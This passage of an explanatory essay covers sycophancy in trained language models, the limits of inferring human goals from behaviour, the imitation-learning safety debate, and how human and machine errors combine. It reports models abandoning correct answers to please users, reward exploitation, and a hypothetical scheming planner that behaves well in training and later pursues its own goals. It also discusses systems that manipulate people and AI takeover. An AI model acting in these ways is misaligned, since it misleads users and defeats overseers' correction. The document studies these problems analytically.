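The models' tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, pretrained models largely kept their answers. Every further-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers in which the models were equally confident. When the user also suggested a different answer, most of the further-trained versions gave up confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones.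 A model weighing evidence should be harder to sway when it is more confident, so this looks like compliance.

Some of the later versions had learned only from examples of good answers and had not yet been trained on preferences, so ratings can't be the only cause of the habit. The people who write example answers may teach a model to be accommodating before a rater rewards it. Training a model to be friendlier may have a similar effect. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, cites a Nature paper from April 2026 titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

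The 13 versions are small and come from earlier generations than the leading models of 2026, whose developers have had time to respond to the GPT-4o episode. The leading models may give way at very different rates.

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for the sycophancy that optimisation adds. The engineer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and makes the penalty just large enough that training leaves the model no more sycophantic than before. In the example with the 0.2 lead, the penalty would be 0.2. This would not remove any sycophancy the model already had. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, even when it is polite and half-stated, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

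The engineer can apply the penalty only if they know the user's belief is false. They can know this when the question is about history or arithmetic. But many ratings concern what people want, and then the engineer has to decide which of people's choices were mistakes, with no correct answers to check against.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

Consider a woman who orders dessert every evening and says every morning that she regrets it. An assistant that wants to help her needs to know whether she wants the dessert. It could explain her behaviour in any of these ways:

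| What she wants | How she decides | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Keep the dessert menu away from her |
| Dessert, and a reputation for discipline | Chooses well, and expresses regret for show | Order the dessert and ignore the regret |
| As little pleasure as possible | Always picks the option that serves her goal worst | Make her meals as dull as it can |
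| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit that has no connection with any goal | Nothing, since no outcome is better for her |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Chooses perfectly | Leave everything as it is |

Some of these explanations are absurd, but all five predict the same orders and the same complaints. Watching her for another year would not help, because each explanation can account for whatever she does next.

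Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a goal R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a decision rule p, which turns a goal into behaviour. The pair fits the person if p(R) equals what the person does. For any behaviour and any goal, some decision rule turns that goal into that behaviour, because there is always a rule that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is.

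The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data on the person's behavior wouldn't change it. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever policy an AI follows, some possible goal makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake the AI could have made. Without assumptions about how people err, the AI can't rule that goal out.

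Reward models avoid the difficulty by using the logistic formula, which assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what is better for them but make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The formula allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a bias leads raters to choose the more agreeable answer 55% of the time, the reward model learns that bias as if it were one of their values.

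### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. That principle seems like it should rule out the theory that the woman seeks misery and always fails to find it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behaviour is a million characters long. A goal and rule that together fit her behaviour can't be much shorter, because running the rule on the goal reproduces the behaviour. The explanations "she wants nothing and does all this anyway" and "she wants to do exactly what she does" each take only a few more than the million characters, so both are close to the shortest possible.

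The reasonable explanation of a person's behavior must also specify which of her acts are errors and how large each error is. For instance, anchoring on an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A full account of someone's goals and errors would need thousands of details like this, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

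We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Any explanation that fits the behaviour will still fit if the goal is reversed and the decision rule reverses it back before acting. This change makes the program only a few characters longer.

The proof that the absurd explanations are simple assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is complex. They point to the details of human bias and to the fact that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring people's goals from their actions. They could be wrong about this, but the reversal argument doesn't depend on it.

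People nevertheless work out what their friends want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. Their result therefore leaves open the possibility that an AI could learn what people want, but shows that somebody would have to supply such assumptions.

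Looking inside a person might supply some of the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the game with a strong hand. She may want money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging her chances from his confident manner. She makes the same bet in both cases but uses different calculations. An observer who could read those calculations and knew what each part stood for might be able to tell which goal she had. Nobody understands the human brain in enough detail to do this.

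### Three ways to supply the missing assumptions

The most direct approach is to assume a particular kind of error. Suppose the woman rates the pleasure of a dessert at 5 and the later harm to her health at 8, but halves the weight of anything that isn't immediate. In the restaurant, she weighs a pleasure of 5 against a harm of 4 and orders the dessert. If she chooses on Monday for a meal on Thursday, she halves both numbers, weighs 2.5 against 4, and picks fruit. An assistant that assumes this rule can infer from her change of mind that the harm outweighs the pleasure, and can help her keep to Monday's choice. Researchers have built programs that estimate people's preferences and biases of this kind together.

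A woman who forgot on Monday how good the dessert is could change her mind in the same way. Her choice on Thursday would then be the better informed one, and an assistant that held her to Monday's choice would be helping her keep to a mistake. An assistant with a wrong model of human error can do worse than one with no model, because it will be confident as well as mistaken.

This approach works better for a narrow bias that nearly everyone would reject. A supplier could show raters the same factual answer twice, once after the user has agreed with it and once after the user has denied it. Any difference in the ratings comes from the user's opinion, and the supplier can subtract it. The supplier still has to assume that the user's opinion shouldn't affect the rating, but few people would object to that for questions of fact.

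An assistant could also ask people to correct themselves. The woman's regret is a kind of correction, and a loan officer might withdraw a rating after learning that the borrower had repaid. But corrections are more behaviour from the same person, so the assistant needs a reason to trust them more than the original choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order. In another study, people sometimes reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument that a certain choice was rational. People also tend to overlook their own biases.

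These findings give the most reason to doubt corrections that come from reflection alone. An officer is better placed to judge a case after learning a new fact about the borrower, but if she has only thought about the case again, any change in her judgment may come from a change in mood.

A system that learns from people's corrections may also influence those corrections. Armstrong and Mindermann give the mild example of a program that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like what they bought. A more capable system could score well by changing people until their wants were easy to satisfy.

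The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this means what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. "Coherent" means that the AI would act on the wishes these improved selves shared and hold back where their wishes conflicted.

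The proposal explains why a rater's ignorance shouldn't limit an AI permanently. If the raters would have preferred the correcting answer once they knew the facts, the AI should give it. The right course is much less clear when the improvement is to a person's character. The woman may wish on Monday that she were more disciplined and on Thursday that she were more relaxed, and someone has to choose which wish guides the extrapolation. The order in which she hears facts and arguments may also affect what she ends up wanting, just as the order of questions affected people's answers in the studies.

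Extrapolated volition therefore relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't provide. It describes a goal that many people might accept but doesn't supply a method for finding it, and nobody can interview the improved people to check the result.

### The case for copying people, flaws included

An engineer could avoid having to separate goals from errors in human behaviour by building a system that imitates people, including their mistakes. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction.

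They mainly argue that an AI that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, since no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator is by definition good at imitating people, so anyone who expects it to do this needs to explain how such a large error would survive training. They consider imitators much less dangerous than systems that plan over the long term to achieve a goal as competently as possible.

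Avoiding extinction is a very low standard. A perfect copy of the bank's officer would meet it and still mark down the self-employed. The argument also applies most directly to pretraining, because training on rewards moves the model away from imitation and towards whatever scores well.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises one of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer. David Krueger points out that people plan, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan too, and it may learn a slightly wrong version. A person plans over a limited period and is eventually satisfied. An imitator might learn to plan without these limits and pursue a goal by every available means.

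Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would correct this, since no person in it behaves like an unlimited planner. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't take over the world first to make sure the wording is right. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online debate about using copies of people to prevent dangerous AI, Krueger suggests that neural networks may learn in sudden steps, and that a network could discover planning in general before it learned the limits on how humans plan. It would then be dangerous for a period in the middle of training. Experiments could in principle settle whether networks learn this way.

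Another objection is that a scheming planner could form inside the imitator, behave well during training to avoid correction, and act on its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a planner would do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that imitates people, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or put its capacity to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how engineers design the network.

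They also consider an imitator that infers it is continuing a story about a superintelligent machine. They argue that it would write what a human author would write, and that no human author knows a plan that would really take over the world. This is a fair answer about extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms, since a model can copy ordinary deceit from a story without a superhuman plan.

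The effort that imitation requires is a more practical problem. In the online debate, Wei Dai argued that a safe imitation has to reproduce people in great detail, including biases and odd associations unrelated to the task. A dangerous AI could do without most of that detail and might therefore be built first. Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations it will meet. Dai asked how engineers could direct the effort towards people's values and strategic reasoning and away from their quirks. To do that, they would have to know which parts of human behaviour are quirks, and imitation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

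Dai's human safety problems are harder to answer, because an AI that faithfully copied people would be as unreliable in unfamiliar situations as they are. The fact that nobody has gained total control over humanity offers little reassurance, since this may be only because nobody has been able to. There is no record of anyone who had that power and declined to use it.

Even perfect copies of a person would also put human judgement into new circumstances. They could run much faster than a person and in very large numbers, which the opening post of the debate lists as advantages. A loan officer's temper might be tolerable in one branch but not in a million copies running at once with no colleague to overrule them.

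Cohen responds that a copy with slightly wrong values would still be very far from indifferent to human life, and that operators could keep control by giving copies tasks that people can do. This is plausible for ordinary office work, but less convincing for the job that *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes, which is to police the world so that no one builds a dangerous AI. No group of people has ever held that job, so the copies would have no record of how people behave in it to learn from.

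## When human and machine errors cancel and when they add up

If a bank averages two scores for the same loan application, some of their error usually cancels. The invented bank's officer scored self-employed applicants 3 points too low on average, with a scatter of 4 points, which gave her a mean squared error of 25. Suppose the bank averages her scores with those of a model whose scores also scatter by 4 points, independently of hers. Averaging halves the noise variance from 16 to 8. The bias of the average is midway between the two biases, so the total error depends on whether the model scores these applicants too high or too low.

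| The model's scores for the self-employed | Error of the model alone | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too high | 25 | 8 |
| Right on average | 16 | 10.25 |
| 3 points too low, like the officer's | 25 | 17 |
| Identical to the officer's in every case | 25 | 25 |

If the model has inherited the officer's bias, as in the third row, averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. In the last row nothing cancels, but the average of two scores never has a larger mean squared error than the worse of the two.

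A loan decision is a yes or a no, though, and that guarantee doesn't carry over to yes/no decisions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled a person who has some evidence about a yes/no question, receives a machine's view and then decides. Both answers are equally likely at the outset. The result depends on four quantities:

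- Capability (τ) measures how much evidence a party has, with τ_H for the human and τ_A for the machine. Working alone, a party is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
- Overlap (λ) is the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has.
- Trust (β) is how heavily the person weighs the machine's evidence. At 1 she takes it at face value, and below 1 she discounts it.
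- Awareness (α) is how much of the overlap she allows for, from all of it at 1 to none at 0.

A person with an awareness of 0 shows correlation neglect, which means that she treats overlapping evidence as independent and so counts it twice.

Each party's evidence adds up to a number that is positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The person multiplies her own number by a weight w_H and the machine's by a weight w_A, adds the results and goes by the sign. Kong and colleagues derive the weights from her trust and awareness:

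w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) ÷ (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) ÷ (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

The pair is then right with probability Φ(r), where:

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) ÷ √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A))

The last term under the root is the penalty for shared evidence. It grows with the overlap and makes the pair less accurate.

Suppose the officer has 20 equally useful facts about an applicant and the model has 10, with each fact adding 0.1 to capability. Then τ_H is 2 and τ_A is 1. Alone, the officer is right 84.1% of the time and the model 76.0%. The table shows the pair's accuracy when they have two facts in common and when they have nine.

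| How the officer uses the model | Two facts shared (λ = 0.2) | Nine facts shared (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Adds the two signals as if they were independent | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Does the same, but gives the model a fifth of the weight | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Allows correctly for the overlap | 87.5% | 84.2% |

When there is little overlap, ignoring it does almost no harm. But with nine shared facts, the officer who adds the signals does worse than she would without the model. She gains only one new fact and counts nine of the 21 different facts twice, so those nine can outweigh the rest if they happen to mislead.

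The drop to 83.4% comes from how she combines the model's facts with her own, not from a flaw in the model, since its facts are as good as hers.

Even perfect weighting gains only a tenth of a point at the higher overlap, because the model's score combines the one new fact with nine the officer already knew. If she saw that fact by itself, she would have 21 separate facts and be right 84.7% of the time. This gives a bank reason to design a screen that shows the officer the facts used by the model that she may have missed, as well as an overall score.

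### Which party does best

Kong and colleagues divide the possible cases into three regions. They call them complementarity, where the pair does best; impairment, where the unaided human does; and automation, where the machine alone does. For a person who ignores the overlap entirely, the pair beats the human when:

τ_A > τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

It beats the machine when:

τ_A < τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) ÷ 4βλ

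For an officer who is right 84.1% of the time and takes the model at face value, the boundaries are as follows.

| Overlap | Officer alone does best | Pair does best | Model alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Model's accuracy below 96.5% | Above 96.5% |
| 0.5 | Never | Below 89.8% | Above 89.8% |
| 0.9 | Below 81.4% | Between 81.4% and 85.0% | Above 85.0% |

At an overlap of 0.9, the pair does best only when the model's accuracy is close to the officer's. Improving the model can also make the pair less accurate. If the model goes from guessing to being right 70% of the time, the pair's accuracy falls from 84.1% to about 83.1%, because the officer now has more evidence to count twice. The pair does not get back to 84.1% until the model's accuracy reaches 81.4%.

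In this model, correlation neglect can make the pair do worse than the better party alone, but it can't make the pair do worse than both, which is the strongest version of the inheritance claim. Impairment occurs only when the machine is weaker than the human, and automation only when it is stronger, so a pair that does worse than one party still matches or beats the other.

A person who weighed everything correctly would do at least as well as the better of the human and the machine alone, however much their information overlapped. Kong and colleagues conclude that when a pair does worse than this, the cause is how people use the information, not the information itself. This follows from their assumptions, including that the machine reports the strength of its evidence accurately. A machine that overstated that strength could mislead even a perfect reasoner.

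Lower trust can protect a person who ignores overlap. A machine can hurt her only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, which is 0.5 at full trust and 0.9 at a trust of 0.2. In the example with nine shared facts, giving the model a fifth of the weight does about as well as correctly accounting for the overlap. But when only two facts are shared, the same low trust loses nearly two points. The model alone then beats the pair once it is right 88.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% at full trust. Training staff to trust a machine more, or less, can therefore help or hurt depending on the overlap.

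### Where overlap comes from

Making a model bigger does not necessarily reduce its overlap with the people it advises. If 40 facts bear on a loan and the officer knows 20 of them, she will know about half of the facts that a model learns at random, whether it learns 10 or 30. To lower the overlap, an engineer has to choose what the model learns. Kong and colleagues suggest training it to predict what people miss.

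By contrast, a model fitted to the officer's past decisions uses only facts from files that she also read, so its overlap with her is close to 1. Such a model can successfully replace her because it removes the noise in her decisions, but it can still add little when used alongside her. It might make her more consistent on days when she is stricter than usual, but Kong's model leaves out that kind of inconsistency.

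The officer and the model can make the same mistake without sharing a bias if they have the bad luck to read the same misleading file. But a model that learned from the officer to distrust self-employed applicants will repeat her mistake whatever the file contains. In both cases, the bank has less reason to trust their decision than their agreement suggests.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how doctors and language models fail in different ways. Doctors make more errors when tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models make up facts and can change their answer when the same information arrives in a different order. These differences suggest the errors should often cancel, but a model trained on medical text may have absorbed the rules of thumb that mislead doctors.

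The names of the errors don't settle whether they cancel or add up more often. Doctors and models both show anchoring, but a doctor may fix on a first impression while a model reacts to the order of the words in its instructions, and they may do so with different patients. The paper concludes that a hospital has to measure how much their errors overlap on the same cases. Lists of each one's typical weaknesses can't show how often both are wrong about the same patient.

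### Why no fixed rule for combining answers is safe

Kong's results assume a particular kind of evidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) dropped that assumption in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* and asked whether any rule for combining two opinions is always safe. They required only that both parties be calibrated, meaning that if a party gives a group of applicants a 60% chance of repaying, 60% of them do.

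Any fixed rule that turns the human's and the machine's probabilities into a yes or a no does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same party. This includes averaging the probabilities and following the more confident party.

An invented batch of 120 loan applications shows how this can happen.

| Applicants | Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Average | What happens |
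|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | 45% | All repay |
| 20 | 60% | 0% | 30% | All default |
| 70 | 0% | 30% | 15% | All default |

Suppose a loan officer and a model assess the same 120 applicants, 30 of whom will repay. The officer gives 50 people, including all 30 who will repay, a 60% chance of repaying and gives the other 70 no chance. The model gives 100 people, including the same 30, a 30% chance and gives the other 20 no chance. Both are calibrated, because the share of each group that repays matches the predicted chance. If each approves anyone whose chance is above 50%, the officer makes the right decision for 100 of the 120 applicants, while the model refuses everyone and is right about 90.

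A bank that averages the estimates, or follows whichever party is more confident, also refuses everybody and gets 90 right, the same as the less accurate party. If the officer and the model swap roles in a second batch of 120, each party gets 190 of the 240 applications right, while either rule gets 180. The bank is then less accurate than both parties, even though all of their estimates are calibrated.

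When the officer and the model agree, the rule always follows their shared answer, so its failure must come from the cases where they disagree. They disagree about 100 applicants, and the rule decides 40 of those cases correctly, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

Peng and colleagues build batches in the same way for the general proof. If a rule doesn't always follow the officer, it contradicts her for some combination of estimates. They construct a batch around that combination in which the rule does worse than the officer and no better than the model. They then do the same for the model. Mixing the batches keeps both the officer and the model calibrated, and the rule does worse than either of them in the mixture.

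The theorem shows that bad situations exist for every such rule, not that they are common. It covers yes/no decisions and does not obviously extend to questions with more possible answers. Averaging is still safe when the output is a score and the bank measures error by squaring each miss. But the theorem does show that good judgement by both human and machine doesn't guarantee a good joint decision. In the example, nobody was biased or careless, and the bank still turned down all 60 people who would have repaid.

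### What certainty, independence or shared records would change

The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, following that prediction is always right, whatever the other party predicts. A bank could therefore leave decisions to the officer and let the model overrule her only when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues describe this as one party catching the other's obvious errors.

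The exception does not cover near-certainty. If a person's or program's judgments made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time overall, they may still be right far less often when the other party disagrees, and those are the cases the rule has to settle. The exception is narrow in practice because few people or programs are always right when they report 100% confidence.

Independent errors can also make blended decisions more accurate. If three loan officers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they always make the same mistakes. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine err independently, particularly if the machine learned from people.

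Assuming that human and machine errors are independent can become riskier as the machine improves. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a method that multiplies a model's probabilities by the rates at which a person confuses each answer with another. The method assumes that, for any given true answer, the person's guess is independent of the model's. They proved that as the model approaches the best possible predictor, this assumption fails and the combined probabilities become less calibrated.

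The invented bank could solve its problem completely if it had records of the officer's and the model's estimates for each applicant, along with the outcomes. In the first batch, everyone who got 60% from the officer and 30% from the model repaid. The officer had flagged the 70 bad risks that the model missed, and the model had flagged the 20 that she missed, so the applicants whom neither had ruled out were all good. An analyst with these records would see the pattern and get all 240 cases right, which someone who knew only how good each party was alone could not do.

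The same requirement explains why Kong's ideal reasoner does so well. To weigh the evidence correctly, she has to know the overlap, and she can learn it only by seeing how her judgements and the machine's vary together.

Nalisnick and colleagues find a similar limit on systems that send each case to either the person or the machine. The program that assigns the cases must identify which cases each handles better. If the person relies on something the program can't observe, such as an applicant's manner in an interview, the program will sometimes assign cases wrongly, however much data it has.

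### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), where g is the difference in standard deviations.

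The same three researchers then built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results. It covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and shares almost no studies with the earlier review. The October 2026 run used 420 papers and found similar results. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

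The comparison with the better party is less secure than the comparison with humans. Its 171 results come from only 54 experiments, and without eight outlying experiments the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The gain over humans may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The automated method can also make mistakes. When a second AI system rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the papers. It found no errors in the means or sample sizes.

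Results varied widely around both averages, depending partly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. In the 2024 review, pairs beat both parties by 0.46 when the human was better alone, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better alone. Two of the review's examples come from a single set of experiments with the same design and AI accuracy.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Pair |
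|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This skill mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. The explanation is plausible but untested. People may also notice things the machine misses on tasks they do well, and low overlap between human and machine errors could then produce the same pattern.

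The kind of task seemed to matter too. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when creating something open-ended such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. This may be because in creative work the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine, while in most of the decision experiments both did the whole task.

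*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of the same question. A language model and a person each had a piece in a maze, and the model chose who moved. The three models that could solve the mazes alone gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. But the model could see both routes, and a bank usually lacks that knowledge of relative strengths. The only human players were four of the researchers.

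### Whether "the better party" is a fair standard

Both reviews compare the pair with either the human or the AI, whichever scored higher in the experiment. This biases the comparison slightly against the pair. If the human and the AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the reviews then compare the pair with a score inflated by that luck.

The size of the tilt depends on how precisely the experiment measured each party. If the human, the AI and the pair are all equally good, and the experiment measures each with 50 people or an equally noisy set of trials, the higher of the two solo scores will on average be about 0.08 standard deviations too high. The tilt could produce the whole shortfall of 0.35 only if the experiments had fewer than three people in each group. It also can't explain why pairs beat both parties when the human was stronger, because it makes the pair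 look worse in those cases too.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows beforehand which party will be better. A firm's staff might get 80% right on one task and its software 70%, with the figures reversed on a second task. If staff working with the software get 77% on both, they fall three points short of the better party each time, but they beat the 75% average the firm would get by giving both tasks to its staff alone. Pairing would be the sensible choice until the firm had tested staff and software separately. After that, it should assign each task to the stronger one, unless it needs a person involved for legal or ethical reasons.

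### Why a shortfall doesn't mean that flaws add up

These results do not prove that people and machines pass on their faults to each other. In the experiments covered by the 2024 review, pairs performed much better on average than humans working alone. The review also says that pairs performed worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which sounds like worse than both, but its figures show that this was not true on average.

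The hotel reviews show a typical shortfall. Of 100 reviews, people alone misjudged 45, the AI alone 27, and the pair 31, four more than the AI. If the pair had kept every answer on which both agreed and tossed a coin for the rest, it would have misjudged about 36, so the people probably settled disagreements better than chance. They rejected some of the AI's correct answers, but the pair still made far fewer errors than the people's and the AI's separate errors combined.

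The shortfall supports the milder claim that some human error survives in the joint output, but it doesn't identify the cause. A pair can fall short because the person ignores good advice, accepts bad advice (automation bias is one reason), or counts shared evidence twice. A bank would need to know the cause to fix the problem, because encouraging the officer to trust the model more would help with the first and make the other two worse.

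To find out whether human and machine errors cancel or add up, researchers need to record the person's judgment before seeing the machine's answer, that answer, and the person's final choice. ChatBench, a set of experiments with online workers, recorded all three.

### What people did with a chatbot's answers

Kong and colleagues used ChatBench to estimate the quantities in their model. Workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from one of two chatbots and then gave a final answer. The analysis used 2,199 answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with a chatbot's help.

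| Chatbot | Chatbot alone | Worker and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference between workers with the weaker Llama and Llama alone was small enough to be due to chance. The workers treated both chatbots in much the same way, so the two results differed mostly because of the chatbots' abilities.

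The clearest finding is that workers trusted the chatbots too little. Kong and colleagues estimate their trust at 0.285, where 1 would mean giving the chatbot's evidence the weight it deserved. Other methods gave figures between 0.22 and 0.37.

When a worker's first answer and GPT-4o's differed, the worker followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the answer more likely to be right followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and would have raised the pair's accuracy to 87.7%. For Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and how often the chatbot got that question right, while the workers could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

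The estimates of overlap are much less certain. One method gives an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with more overlap in mathematics (0.20) than in physics (0.04) and none in moral reasoning. Another method gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses their order. Kong and colleagues prefer the first method because it measures overlap more directly, but it relies on how well people in general did on each question rather than on what the individual worker knew.

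The two methods' estimates of awareness differ even more, at 0.315 and the maximum of 1. Both are inconsistent with workers ignoring overlap completely, but the data can't show whether workers allowed for about a third of it or all of it.

ChatBench is therefore a poor test of whether double-counting does harm. With trust at 0.285, a machine could hurt these workers only if the overlap were above 0.86, and both estimates are far lower. The harm the theory describes would be more likely where people trust the machine and it has learned from the same files they use, as at the invented bank. The chatbots are also old by the standards of late 2026, and with stronger ones, the machine alone would probably give the best results on more tasks.

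### Combined diagnoses

Human and machine errors can cancel in medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled diagnoses by doctors and language models of the same written cases, more than 2,100 in all, to simulate groups of different sizes and mixtures. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the mixed groups were significantly more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems. Adding a single AI to a group of doctors improved its diagnoses, and so did adding doctors to a group of AIs. Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to the different kinds of errors that people and models make.

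The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. The reason may be that two wrong answers are less likely to match when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time and a model 70%, with unrelated errors. On a yes/no question, they always agree when both are wrong, so when they agree they are right only 78% of the time. If there are 20 equally tempting wrong diagnoses, they will rarely pick the same one by accident, and when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. Agreement is less informative if the doctor and the model tend to make the same mistake.

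The groups were simulated, so these results show what a good method can achieve by combining separate opinions, not what happens when doctors and machines interact. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a very different result. Half of its 50 doctors had access to a language model while they worked through written cases. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so very little of the useful information available to the other doctors made it into their answers.

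In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who saw an AI's advice corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but sometimes abandoned correct ones. The net effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the doctor was to begin with. If advice led doctors to fix 40% of their wrong diagnoses and abandon 10% of their right ones, a doctor who started with 75 right out of 100 would gain 10 and lose 7.5, a slight improvement. A doctor who started with 90 right would gain 4 and lose 9, and so become less accurate.

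## How errors pass between people and the machines that advise them

When the loan officer at the invented bank sees the lending model's score, a flaw can enter her decision in two ways. She may follow a wrong score and so adopt the model's error. She may also overrule a correct score because she distrusts self-employed people, which puts a human error back into a decision the model would have got right.

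Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications and the officer overrules it 14 times. If she corrects 6 mistakes and reverses 8 right answers, the bank gets 78 decisions right. If a colleague also overrules the model 14 times but corrects 10 mistakes and reverses 4 right answers, the bank gets 86 right. Overruling the model improves the results only when more than half of the changes correct mistakes. A bank that only counts how often its staff disagree with the model would rate these two officers the same.

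*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites data on RisCanvi, a program that officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prison inmates will reoffend. The officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, so they can correct at most that share of its assessments. Only 18% of the inmates whom the program classed as high risk went on to reoffend, and the officials don't see that figure when they use the program. These two figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it, because an inmate can be a high risk without being more likely than not to reoffend, and closer supervision may have prevented some offences.

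Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and see who follows it. Agudo and colleagues cite a study in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a program wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to abandon a program after seeing it make even minor mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

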